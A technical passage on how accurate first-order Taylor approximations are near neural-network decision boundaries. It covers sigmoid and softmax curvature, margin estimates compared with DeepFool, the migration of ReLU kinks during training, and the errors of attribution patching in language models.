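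The pair at ±0.5 is well within the limit, and adding the quadratic term improves the loss estimate from 0.378 to 0.495. But the same term makes the probability estimate worse, changing it from −0.235 to −0.264, an error of 8%. Reducing the probability error to about 1% requires the cubic term.

Averaging the gradients at the two members, as in the section on counterfactual pairs, gives the exact change in loss here, since 0.378 and 0.622 average to 0.5. When the logit is linear, this works for any pair with logits +a and −a, because the loss is −z/2 plus a function that contains all the curvature and has the same value at both members.

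### The network's own curvature

In a deep network the logit is usually curved as well. Applying the chain rule twice gives the Hessian of the probability:

∇²p = σ′(z)∇²z + σ″(z)∇z∇zᵀ.

The first term is the network's curvature multiplied by the sigmoid's slope, σ′. The second comes from the sigmoid's curvature, σ″, and acts along the gradient. At the boundary, σ″ is zero and σ′ is at its maximum of 0.25, so the second term vanishes and the first is weighted most heavily.

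This extra weight does not increase the relative error, because the gradient of the probability, σ′(z)∇z, grows by the same factor. Dividing the Hessian by σ′(z) leaves

∇²z + (1−2p)∇z∇zᵀ.

Nearness to the boundary therefore removes the curvature added by the sigmoid and leaves the network's own untouched.

In the circle example, the gradient at (0.9, 0) predicts 90% of the change in the logit from there to (1.1, 0). Over the same step, the probability of being outside the circle rises by 0.0997, and the first-order estimate of that rise is 0.0892, an error of just over 10%. Expanding the probability instead of the logit makes almost no difference here because the sigmoid is nearly straight over this range.

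The loss has a different combination of the same two terms. If the correct label is the one with positive logits,

∇²ℓ = −(1−p)∇²z + p(1−p)∇z∇zᵀ.

Neither term vanishes at the boundary, and the two can cancel or add up. With the label "outside", moving from (1.1, 0) to (0.9, 0) raises the loss by 0.199, and the first-order estimate is 0.197, an error of 1%. With the label "inside", moving from (0.9, 0) to (1.1, 0) raises the loss by 0.201, but the estimate is 0.163, an error of 19%. The circle's curvature offsets the curvature of the loss in the first case and adds to it in the second. An accurate estimate of the loss is therefore weak evidence that the logit is close to linear.

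In a ReLU network, ∇²z is zero wherever it exists. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) therefore measures the curvature of such a network's boundary with finite differences, which amounts to replacing the boundary with a smooth approximation. The term ∇²z needs the same treatment if the formulas are to describe steps that cross many regions. (The next section reports measurements of this curvature in trained networks.)

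### More than two classes

With more than two classes, p becomes a vector of softmax probabilities, and the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits is

diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If a step changes the logits by a₁, a₂ and so on, the curvature along it is

Σ pₖaₖ² − (Σ pₖaₖ)².

This is the variance of the changes, with each class weighted by its probability. It is zero if all the logits change by the same amount, and close to zero if one class has nearly all the probability. With two classes whose logit difference changes by 1, the variance is p(1−p) again.

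Korbit and Zanon (2026), in *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy*, give the full Hessian for changes to the weights. The same chain rule holds for changes to the input:

∇²ℓ = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σ (pₖ − yₖ)∇²zₖ.

The rows of J are the gradients of the logits, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) makes a similar split and notes that the part due to the loss cannot represent negative curvature. Any negative curvature in the loss must therefore come from the network's own curvature.

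Korbit and Zanon also split the softmax matrix into two parts. The first is the two-class curvature p(1−p) with respect to the gap between the correct logit and a smooth maximum of the rival logits, where p is the probability of the correct class. The second is the variance of the logit changes across the rivals, multiplied by the rivals' total probability. This second part is zero when there are two classes and small when one rival has nearly all the remaining probability.

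Variance among the rivals' logit changes can alter the loss even when the first-order estimate is zero. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.5 and two rivals have 0.25 each. If a step raises one rival's logit by 1 and lowers the other's by 1, the first-order terms cancel, but the loss rises by 0.24. The quadratic term gives a rise of 0.25.

### When second-order terms change an explanation

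Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, examined whether the quadratic term changes a heatmap. Their first-order explanation is the change Δ to the image that maximises

g·Δ − λ‖Δ‖²,

where g is the gradient of the loss and λ penalises long changes. The solution is proportional to g. The second-order explanation adds ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the image, and its solution is (2λI − H)⁻¹g. They choose λ large enough for this maximum to exist.

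For a ReLU network, they derive

H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ,

where the columns of W are the gradients of the logits. This formula makes H manageable even though it has as many rows as the image has colour values. With 1,000 classes, the main computation involves a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, and finding the eigenvalues and eigenvectors for a 50-layer ResNet took about 4.2 seconds.

Their theorem concerns confident predictions with many classes. Suppose each of the c − 1 other classes has the same tiny probability ε. As c grows while cε stays near zero, H becomes approximately rank one, which means that the loss curves almost entirely in one direction, parallel to g. The second-order explanation is then approximately a rescaled copy of the first-order one, so the heatmaps are nearly identical after normalisation. In the proof, the softmax matrix has one eigenvalue of about cε and c − 2 eigenvalues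 of about ε. The largest is therefore about 1,000 times the others with 1,000 classes, but only ten times with ten.

The theorem describes the direction of the second-order explanation but does not imply that the quadratic term is small. Under its assumptions, H is approximately ggᵀ/(1−p), where p is the probability of the predicted class. If p is 0.99 and a step raises the loss by 0.01 to first order, the quadratic term adds another 0.005, half the linear term. At a two-class tie, a step that changes a linear logit by the same amount has a quadratic term a quarter as large as the linear one. The heatmap for a confident prediction can therefore be reliable even when the linear estimate of the change in loss is not.

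Singla and colleagues tested the theorem on 1,000 random ImageNet images with the 50-layer ResNet. They rescaled the two explanations to the same length and measured the difference between them. The explanations were nearly the same for confident predictions but could differ substantially for unconfident ones. They found a similar trend in SE-ResNet-50, which is not piecewise linear because it has sigmoid units. They conjecture that second-order explanations are more faithful when confidence is low, but the experiment compared the explanations only with each other, not with the network's response to altered images.

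For a two-class ReLU network, H is p(1−p)∇z∇zᵀ within a linear region, so the loss curves only along the gradient at every level of confidence. The same is true when two of many classes are tied and share nearly all the probability. Singla and colleagues list low confidence and small numbers of classes as open cases, and this formula settles the two-class one. Low confidence often means that an image is near a boundary, but the differences they found at low confidence probably come from probability spread over several rival classes rather than from nearness to a boundary. Their results therefore may not count against linearising there.

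The formula for ReLU networks also leaves out the kinks, so H contains only the curvature of the softmax and the loss. The agreement between the two heatmaps for confident predictions is therefore not evidence that the logits are close to linear between the two members of a counterfactual pair.

### Differentiating the logits

Teney and colleagues differentiate the logits of a softmax network so that the gradient depends on one class only. The gradient of a softmax probability depends on all of them:

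∇p_c = p_c Σ pₖ(∇z_c − ∇zₖ).

Lerma and Lucas warn in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) that this gradient tends to vanish when the output is near saturation. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which divides a language model's output among the model's components, uses logits partly for this reason.

Using logits also avoids the curvature of the softmax at any distance from the boundary. But the only benefit found so far of being near the boundary is that the sigmoid is nearly linear there, and this doesn't help when expanding a logit, which involves no sigmoid. Being near the boundary can then help only if trained networks happen to be less curved there.

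For a network with sigmoid outputs, using the probability as f instead of the logit changes the Taylor argument but not the training target in gradient supervision. The gradient of the probability is p(1−p)∇z, where z is the logit, so it points the same way as the logit's gradient, and the cosine loss doesn't depend on the gradient's length. This applies to Teney and colleagues' models for sentiment, natural language inference and multi-label image classification, which all end in sigmoid outputs.

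With a softmax, the gradient of a single logit can reflect inputs that don't affect the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) observe in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all the probabilities and the loss unchanged, but can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily. For example, adding 10x₂ to the two logits x₁ and −x₁ changes the gradient of the first from (1, 0) to (1, 10), which is less than 6 degrees from the x₂ axis. For a pair whose members differ only in x₂, the gradient supervision loss is then about 0.005, almost perfect, even though the network gives both members the same probabilities.

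The difference between two logits does not have this problem, because anything added to both cancels out. Probabilities don't have it either, and Lerma and Lucas generally prefer them, except for methods prone to vanishing gradients. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice as still debated. It shows that, before the final ReLU, Grad-CAM's heatmap for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between its logit heatmaps. Taking these differences removes regions that support a rival class. For a counterfactual pair with two known labels, the difference between their logits has the same advantage and does not saturate when the softmax does.

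The same choice arises when measuring approximation errors in language models. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) expands the log-probability of the correct next token, which is minus the loss, so the reported errors come from the curvature of the softmax as well as that of the network.

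## How linear trained networks are near their boundaries

The curvature of a trained network near its boundary has to be measured, because the theorems on random networks do not cover trained ones and the sigmoid's near-linearity at the boundary does not help when one expands a logit. Several studies compare the linear estimate of the margin with the distance to an actual boundary point. Another tracks how the locations of kinks in ReLU networks change during training.

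### What an error in the margin estimate means

The linear estimate of the margin is m = |z|/‖∇z‖. Suppose one moves from the input straight along the gradient (or against it, if z is positive) and meets the boundary after a distance s. The output has changed by |z| over that distance, so its average slope on the way was |z|/s, and

m / s = (average slope on the way to the boundary) / (slope at the input).

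This holds for any network, with or without kinks. If the estimate is too high, the output gets steeper on the way to the boundary, and if it is too low, the output flattens out. In the circle example, the slope at (0.5, 0) is 1 and the average slope from there to the circle is 1.5, so the estimate is 1.5 times the distance.

If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the average slope differs from the slope at the input by at most ½·L·s, which gives

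|m/s − 1| ≤ ½ · (L/‖∇z‖) · s.

Being near the boundary makes s small, and it would help further if L/‖∇z‖, the curvature relative to the gradient, were also smaller there. Conversely, a measured error gives a lower bound on the network's curvature through the same inequality.

### Exact boundary points for one network

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, trained a fully connected network with 12 hidden layers to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10. Its inputs were 200 wavelet coefficients per image, which describe the image's patterns at different scales. Its units apply the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve, so the network's output has no kinks. It classified 84.05% of test images correctly.

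For each image, they searched for the closest "flip point", where the two softmax outputs are equal. The search can stop at a boundary point that is not the nearest, but several optimisation programs almost always found the same point.

The linear estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for images less than 0.01 from the boundary, and by a larger factor, sometimes 20 or more, for more distant images. Few images are within 0.01 of the boundary. Many training images were more than 0.5 away, and two that the paper discusses in detail were 0.178 and 2.14 away.

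Yousefzadeh and O'Leary report that the estimate was generally smaller than both the distance to the boundary along the gradient and the distance to the nearest flip point. The output was therefore up to 20 times as steep at the image as its average on the way to the boundary. By the inequality above, even a factor of 2 at a distance of 0.01 requires L/‖∇z‖ to be at least 100, which means the gradient could change by its own length within that distance. On this reading, the network's output is strongly curved near the boundary.

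There is some reason for caution about the factor of 2, because the estimate for a smooth function has to become accurate as the distance goes to zero, and it is odd that it is still so far off at such short range. The paper does not state whether the estimate expands the softmax outputs or the logits. Saturation of the softmax can't be the cause, since it would make the estimate too high rather than too low. With a linear logit of 4, an estimate from the softmax outputs would be 6.8 times too high. A difference in normalisation could explain a constant factor of 2, though not a factor of 20. The two outputs add up to 1, so dividing one output's distance from 0.5 by the gradient of the difference between the outputs gives exactly half the correct estimate.

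The direction of the gradient was much more useful than the estimated distance. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary searched in that direction until they met the boundary, the point they reached was on average 1.06 times as far away as the closest flip point. In 7% of cases, the search left the range of valid images before reaching the boundary.

They also measured the angle between the gradient and the direction of the closest flip point. The angle tended to grow with distance, and they conclude that the gradient's direction isn't reliable either. The two findings are compatible, because a moderate angle adds little distance. If the boundary is flat, a path at an angle θ to the shortest one is 1/cos θ times as long, so a ratio of 1.06 corresponds to about 19 degrees. An error of 19 degrees hardly matters to an attacker or to someone who wants to know the margin, but it matters more for a heatmap,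 because a heatmap shows the direction.

### The linear estimate against DeepFool

One small network with unusual units is limited evidence for a general conclusion. In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) used 550 image classifiers, grouped into eight tasks, from a 2020 contest on predicting test accuracy. Mouton's later dissertation, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, uses the same classifiers and also checks how accurate the estimated distances are.

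The reference distances come from a modified DeepFool that takes a quarter of each proposed step, can step back if it has crossed the boundary, and runs for up to 100 steps. At the points it returned, the two highest logits differed by at most 0.0001. It also found closer boundary points than a general-purpose optimiser did. The true margin is the distance to the nearest boundary point, so a linear estimate clearly above the DeepFool distance is also above the true margin. An estimate below the DeepFool distance is less conclusive, because the true margin may be smaller too.

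The comparison covered 500 training images and ten networks from each of two tasks. For VGG-style convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the average estimate was too high for all ten networks. For fully convolutional networks on CINIC-10, another set of small photographs, it was close to the DeepFool distance, sometimes slightly above and sometimes slightly below. Within each network, the estimate was accurate for images with very small margins and became less reliable as the margin grew. A repeat with 5,000 images showed the same pattern.

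The dissertation also applied both methods using the first convolutional layer's activations as the input. The estimate was then slightly too low for the CINIC-10 networks and could be far too low or far too high for the CIFAR-10 networks. This is relevant to Teney and colleagues, whose inputs are also vectors from an earlier network.

The errors on CIFAR-10 are opposite in sign to those that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found. The VGG-style networks get steeper on the way to the boundary, while the ship-and-plane network gets flatter. The studies differ in architecture, units and inputs, any of which might explain the difference. In both studies, the estimate is most accurate for inputs very close to the boundary. Because the errors differ in sign, no single correction factor would fix the estimate for other inputs.

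Both works by Mouton also report how well the average margin predicts test accuracy, measured by Kendall's rank correlation. This correlation is 1 if networks with larger margins always have higher test accuracy and around 0 if there is no relation.

| Networks and images | Linear estimate | DeepFool, 2023 paper | DeepFool, dissertation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
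| Network in Network, SVHN | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Fully convolutional with batch normalisation, CINIC-10 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Fully convolutional without it, CINIC-10 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.44 |
| Network in Network, Oxford Flowers | −0.14 | −0.22 | −0.24 |
| Network in Network, Oxford Pets | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| VGG, Fashion-MNIST | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| Network in Network, augmented CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

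The later figures suggest that DeepFool's search caused the large apparent disagreement with the linear estimate in the 2023 figures for the two CINIC-10 tasks. In every task, Mouton and colleagues stopped each search once the distance changed by less than 0.01. According to the dissertation, the CINIC-10 inputs run from 0 to 1, so their margins are about ten times smaller than in the other tasks, and a search with this tolerance stops well short of the boundary. With a tolerance of 0.001, the disagreement mostly disappears.

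More accurate distances did not give better predictions on average, so the quality of the predictions does not show how accurate the distance estimate is. The exception is Mouton and colleagues' constrained margin, which measures the distance to the boundary only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most. Its linear estimate uses the same formula but first projects the gradient onto those directions. Replacing this estimate with DeepFool raised the average correlation from 0.58 to 0.66.

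A likely reason is that the boundary is further away in those directions. In the CINIC-10 task where the paper checked this, the average margin fell quickly when the search used lower-variance directions instead. Edits that a person would notice probably align more with high-variance directions than adversarial changes do. If so, the linear estimate has to cover a greater distance along the directions that separate counterfactual pairs.

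### Kinks that gather at the boundary

Research on ReLU networks gives a more direct reason to doubt that networks are smooth near their boundaries. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) found in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* that late in training, a network's kinks move away from the training examples and collect around the boundary. They call this movement "region migration".

Counting linear regions exactly takes too much computation in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the researchers count kinks near a point instead. Around each image, they pick 25 random directions at right angles to one another and move 0.005 both ways along each, which gives 50 corner points. They pass these points through the network and count the units in each layer that are on at some corners and off at others. Each such unit has a kink that cuts through the neighbourhood. The method is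 approximate because the early layers distort the neighbourhood before it reaches the later ones. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the distortion stayed low for steps of up to 0.014.

The average count around training images typically fell at the start of training, rose until the network fitted its training data, and then fell again. During this last phase, it also fell around test images and, for a network trained on MNIST, around random points. The kinks must therefore have moved to regions that none of the samples covered.

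To locate the kinks, Humayun and colleagues computed the exact regions where the network is linear, on the plane through three training images. The regions are large around the images, and a dense band of kinks runs along the boundary, where the gradient is also largest. They explain that the function needs kinks there because it has to switch from one class to another within a short distance. They have no explanation for why the kinks move there so late in training.

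The falling counts appeared in several kinds of network, including convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a 12-layer language model that predicted the next character of Shakespeare's text. The evidence that the kinks end up at the boundary is narrower, consisting mainly of pictures of slices from small fully connected networks, such as one with four layers of 200 units trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. The paper does not count kinks by distance from the boundary.

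That network also trained for a very long time, making 20,000 passes through its 1,000 digits (100,000 steps with batches of 200). The final fall began after about 10,000 steps, or 2,000 passes. Wider networks reached this phase sooner, and networks that had to memorise random labels reached it later.

Batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs of each unit using averages over a batch of examples, greatly affects these results. Humayun and colleagues left it out of their main experiments because it pulls kinks towards the training data. When they added it to a convolutional network, the counts were higher and the migration weaker. In an 18-layer ResNet with batch normalisation, trained on the full ImageNet dataset, the counts kept rising and there was no sign of migration. Many image networks use batch normalisation and are trained for far fewer than 2,000 passes through their data, so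 region migration may be uncommon in practice. Still, it is the only evidence here that directly compares the two neighbourhoods, and it suggests that networks are smoother near the data than near the boundary.

The timing may also explain an apparent conflict with another experiment. Humayun and colleagues found that networks become more resistant to adversarial examples during the final phase, but *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* measured margins with DeepFool and found that they shrink. In a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the average margin jumped after the first pass through the data and then declined. The paper plots only 40 passes, far fewer than 2,000, though it reports that the trend continues with longer training.

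### From the number of kinks to the size of the remainder

A count of kinks doesn't measure how large they are or whether they cancel. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, give some theory about what it does determine. They add a little random noise to the constants in each layer and define local complexity as the expected density of kinks at a point, averaged over the data. The noise makes the measure less sensitive to the exact position of any one kink.

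A unit contributes more to the density if its input changes quickly near the data, because its kink is then more likely to fall close by. This links kinks to gradients. For a network with a single output, they prove a bound that one can rearrange as

G ≤ (C / (n·c)) · (D + e).

Here G is the average length of the input gradient over the data, and D is the local complexity. The number of layers is n, and c depends on the noise. C is the largest factor by which the layers after any given layer can stretch a distance, and e stands for correction terms that are often small. If C stays the same, a network with few kinks near its data must have short gradients there.

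The bound could help explain why networks become more robust when their kinks move away, since an attacker's small change to the input alters the output less when gradients are short. Patel and Montúfar saw both quantities fall late in training in a four-layer network on 1,000 MNIST digits. They caution that C can also change during training, so the bound may not fully explain what happens.

Having fewer kinks gives the gradient fewer places to change, but it does not always make a Taylor approximation more accurate. The relative error depends on the change in the gradient divided by the gradient's length, which has also become smaller. For example, a network that is almost constant around its training images and switches class abruptly elsewhere has very few kinks near the data, but its gradient there is a very poor guide to the output on the far side of the boundary.

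A function with only two kinks can show this. Suppose the two members of a counterfactual pair are a distance of 1 apart and the logit falls from +4 to −4 between them. It falls at a rate of 1 over the first 0.4, 36 over the next 0.2, and 1 over the last 0.4. The boundary is at the midpoint. The table gives the linear estimate of the margin from three points on the line.

| Distance from the boundary | Logit | Slope | Estimated margin |
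|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.00 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 0.11 | 3.61 | 1 | 3.61 |
| 0.09 | 3.24 | 36 | 0.09 |

The estimate is 8 times too high at the first member and 33 times too high at a distance of 0.11, so the relative error grows on the way to the boundary. But just past the kink, the estimate becomes exact. The width of the steep band determines how close to the boundary an input must be for the estimate to be accurate, and a gradient computed outside the band contains no information about that width.

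The estimate of the change in output across the pair has the same problem. The gradient at either point gives an estimate of 1, but the true change is 8. If the pair were 0.18 apart and centred on the boundary, both points would lie inside the band and the estimate would be exact. A smoother version of the function, with a thousand small kinks at each edge of the band instead of one large one, would give almost the same numbers.

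Gradient supervision computes its gradients at the training examples, which region migration would place outside the band. A gradient that is far too short does not hurt the cosine loss if its direction is right, but a small change to a short gradient alters its direction a lot.

### The shape of the boundary

Some of the evidence cited for local linearity concerns the shape of the boundary rather than the output around it. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* credits Fawzi and colleagues with showing in 2018 that the boundary near natural images is flat in most directions and curved in only a few. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary cite the same work for the view that boundaries are highly curved. Both descriptions can be correct, because a surface in thousands of dimensions can bend sharply in ten directions and be flat in the rest.

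The curvature of the boundary comes from the same Hessian as the remainder, but from only a part of it. At a boundary point, let v be a direction of unit length along the boundary. The curvature of the boundary in that direction has the size

|vᵀ∇²z v| / ‖∇z‖.

For the circle this is 2/2 = 1, which is correct for a radius of 1. Now take a step across the boundary that consists of a distance a along n, the unit vector at right angles to the boundary, and a distance b along v. The quadratic part of the remainder is

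½(a²·nᵀ∇²z n + 2ab·nᵀ∇²z v + b²·vᵀ∇²z v).

The shape of the boundary determines only the last term, relative to the gradient. The first term describes how the output steepens or flattens across the boundary, and matters most for a step straight across. The output can therefore be strongly curved even where the boundary is flat.

Flatness is more useful for a step that runs mostly along the boundary, where b is much larger than a. Many edits probably produce such steps, given how many directions there are. For these steps, the linear estimate is most likely to be wrong in the few directions where the boundary bends. The flatness result doesn't show whether human edits tend to fall in those directions.

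Yousefzadeh and O'Leary looked at the boundary's shape over longer distances. They drew straight lines between pairs of flip points and plotted the network's output along them. The output varied, whereas on a flat boundary it would stay at 0.5. They also drew lines between every pair of correctly classified ships in the test set, and 11% of these lines left the region that the network labels "ship". No line would leave with a linear classifier, because each class would occupy a convex region.

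*Neural Expansion* reports similar figures for MNIST. It tested lines between training and test digits that the network put in the same class. About 89% of these lines stayed in the class for a fully connected network and 96% for a convolutional one. The lines join different images, which are much further apart than the two members of a counterfactual pair should be. The results rule out a boundary that is flat across the whole dataset, but it could still be nearly flat around each image.

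### How far linearity extends in different directions

*Neural Expansion* also measured how far one can move from an image before the linear approximation breaks down. The test used 50 digits and a fully connected network trained on MNIST. At each digit, a singular value decomposition of the network's first derivatives ranked directions in input space by how strongly the last hidden layer responds to them. The test then moved along each direction until the cosine similarity between the network's actual response and the linear prediction fell below 0.95.

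Before training, this distance was between about 0.2 and 0.4 in all directions. After 49 passes through the data, it was about 0.4 in the most sensitive directions and about 1.2 in the least sensitive ones. Training seems to have made the network more linear around its data, which helps first-order methods.

However, the similarity measure includes the starting value as well as the change. Suppose the response at the image is (10, 0), the predicted response after a step is (10, 1) and the true response is (10, −1). The predicted change has the wrong sign, but the predicted and true responses have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and pass the test. In an insensitive direction the response hardly changes, so the similarity can stay high over a long distance whether or not the gradient predicts the change well. The figure of 1.2 may therefore reflect how little the response changes more than how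 linear it is, and the shorter range in the sensitive directions is more informative.

The range is also short compared with the distance to the boundary, which averaged about 11.5 over all tested directions after 50 passes. If both figures use the same units, as they appear to, the linear approximation held over roughly a tenth of that distance in the least sensitive directions.

Adversarial changes also lie more within these directions than natural differences between images do. In the paper's plotted examples, the top five directions often accounted for 80–95% of the loss gradient, but typically for only 20–40% of the difference between two images. A counterfactual edit is smaller than the difference between two unrelated images and may be better targeted, but most of it could still lie outside the directions in which an attack works.

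A theorem in *Neural Expansion* might seem to settle how far the prediction stays the same in a given direction d. It states that the distance to the boundary is at least

(q − δ) / ‖J d‖₁,

where q is the gap between the two highest logits, J contains the gradients of all the logits, and δ is an upper limit on the remainder. The bound follows from the exact expression for the distance in the first section, but the proof takes δ as given. If the gap is 0.5 and the remainder could be as large as 1, the bound is negative and excludes nothing. Inputs near the boundary have small gaps, so they need an especially tight limit on the remainder, and the theorem offers no reason to expect one there.

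These measurements help explain the shrinking margins described earlier. Over training, the distance to the boundary fell in the sensitive directions and grew in the insensitive ones, so the nearest boundary point can come closer while the boundary recedes in most other directions. A smaller margin only partly helps the linear estimate. If the logit at an image stays the same or rises while the margin falls, the average slope between the image and the boundary has to increase, and the scale over which the gradient changes may shrink along with the distance.

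### Distance to the boundary and distance to the other member

Testing whether networks are smoother near their boundaries would require keeping the step length fixed while varying the starting point's distance from the boundary. None of these studies did quite that. In the margin comparisons, the step ends at the boundary, so inputs closer to the boundary get shorter steps. Taylor's theorem predicts the high accuracy at small margins for any smooth function, even one whose curvature is the same everywhere. Region migration is the closest to a fixed-distance comparison, and it suggests that some networks are less smooth near the boundary than near their data.

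Teney and colleagues appeal both to the boundary and to the closeness of the pair, but the first appeal adds little to the second. If the network separates the two members, a small gap between them already implies that they are near the boundary. A large gap remains a problem for the linear approximation even if one member is almost on the boundary. On the circle, the linear estimate of the margin is much better at (0.9, 0) than at (0.5, 0), but if the other member is 1.0 further out along the same line, the estimated change in the logit is off by exactly 1.0 from either starting point.

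## Paired prompts in language models

Researchers who study how language models work routinely linearise between paired inputs. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* pairs the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with one in which Mary gives the bag. The next word should be "Mary" after the first prompt and "John" after the second, so the two are effectively a counterfactual pair. The approximation is in the model's internal activations rather than its input. Researchers can check each estimate against the true effect of a change by running the model once more, and they have done so on a much larger scale than in the image studies.

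### Activation patching and attribution patching

A language model takes a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a logit to every possible next token. Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector called the residual stream for each token position and update it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads copy information from other positions, and an MLP (a small network whose units are called neurons) processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream.

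Activation patching measures how much one of these intermediate values matters. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces an activation with its value from the paired prompt, and runs the rest of the model with that replacement. The resulting change in output is the effect of that activation. For the two names, a natural output is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is a two-class logit with the names as classes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "interchange intervention" and "causal tracing" among the technique's other names.

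Each effect takes a separate run of the model, which adds up quickly. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a first-order estimate:

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a)·(a′ − a).

Here M is the output as a function of the activation, a is the activation's value on the prompt that the model runs on, and a′ is its value on the paired prompt. One run on each prompt gives every a and a′, and one backward pass gives every gradient. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda estimates that attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four runs, which is 30,000 times fewer.

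In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the same estimate to the connections between components. This method identified the subnetworks behind particular tasks better than existing automated methods. As with saliency maps, though, this result requires only that the estimates rank the components roughly correctly.

### Large steps and saturated attention

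In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found the estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers, but bad for the first MLP layer and the whole residual stream. A head's output is usually a small part of the stream, so replacing it is a small change, while replacing the stream changes everything at that position.

Layer normalisation rescales the stream to a fixed length before a component uses it, so the size of a step relative to the stream matters. Suppose the stream is (10, 0), and a component rescales it to length 1 and outputs the second coordinate. A patch that adds (0, 1) changes this output by 0.0995, and the gradient predicts 0.1. If a patch instead replaces an entire stream of (1, 0) with (0, 1), and the output is the first coordinate minus the second after rescaling, the output falls from 1 to −1. The gradient predicts a fall of only 1, because a small change along the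 stream's own direction doesn't affect the rescaled stream.

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention. A head turns its scores for all positions into weights with a softmax, so if only one score varies, its weight follows a sigmoid. If that weight is close to 0 or 1 on the starting prompt but very different on the paired prompt, the gradient misses most of the change, as in the earlier sigmoid example. Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and linearises only what comes after them.

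The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a head raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. This resembles the earlier case of a step almost at right angles to the gradient. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. If the effect through one layer almost cancels the rest, the estimate becomes larger when that layer's gradient is set to zero.

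Kramár and colleagues also tried a pair of unrelated text fragments, one about worries over a festival and one about rules and regulations. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective there than on carefully matched prompts, which counts somewhat against the idea that the approximation works because the prompts are close. But they tried only one such pair, and they judged effectiveness by whether the method found the components with the largest effects with little compute. They did not test whether the estimated effect sizes were accurate. A single neuron's activation may also change only slightly even when the prompts have nothing in common.

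Other evidence suggests that single neurons act almost linearly. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted individual neurons by up to 2 in either direction and recorded the probability of the correct answer. The correlation between shift and probability was at least 0.95 for 92–97% of neurons in six of seven models, but for only 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. Predictions got worse for larger shifts and when many neurons moved at once. However, the gradients matched the fitted slopes well in size but often had the opposite sign, which is hard to reconcile with linearity because a nearly straight curve should have nearly the same slope as its tangent.

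### Errors on the most important components

Zhang and Wang measured the size of the errors in models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their name-swap pairs resemble the John and Mary example. For prompts that ask for a fact, they replaced the third token with a random one. They did the same for "Greater-Than" prompts, which state that a war lasted from one year to another but stop after the first two digits of the second year, so that the model has to complete it with a later date.

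The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last three columns show estimates that require more computation. One adds the second-order term to the first-order estimate, another does this in five smaller steps, and the third is integrated gradients with ten steps.

| Pairs | Model | Attribution patching | Second-order | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients |
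|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | GPT-2 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Name swap | Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Name swap | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Name swap | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Name swap | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Fact, random token | Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Fact, random token | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
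| Fact, random token | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Fact, random token | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Fact, random token | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |
| Greater-Than, random token | GPT-2 | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Greater-Than, random token | Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
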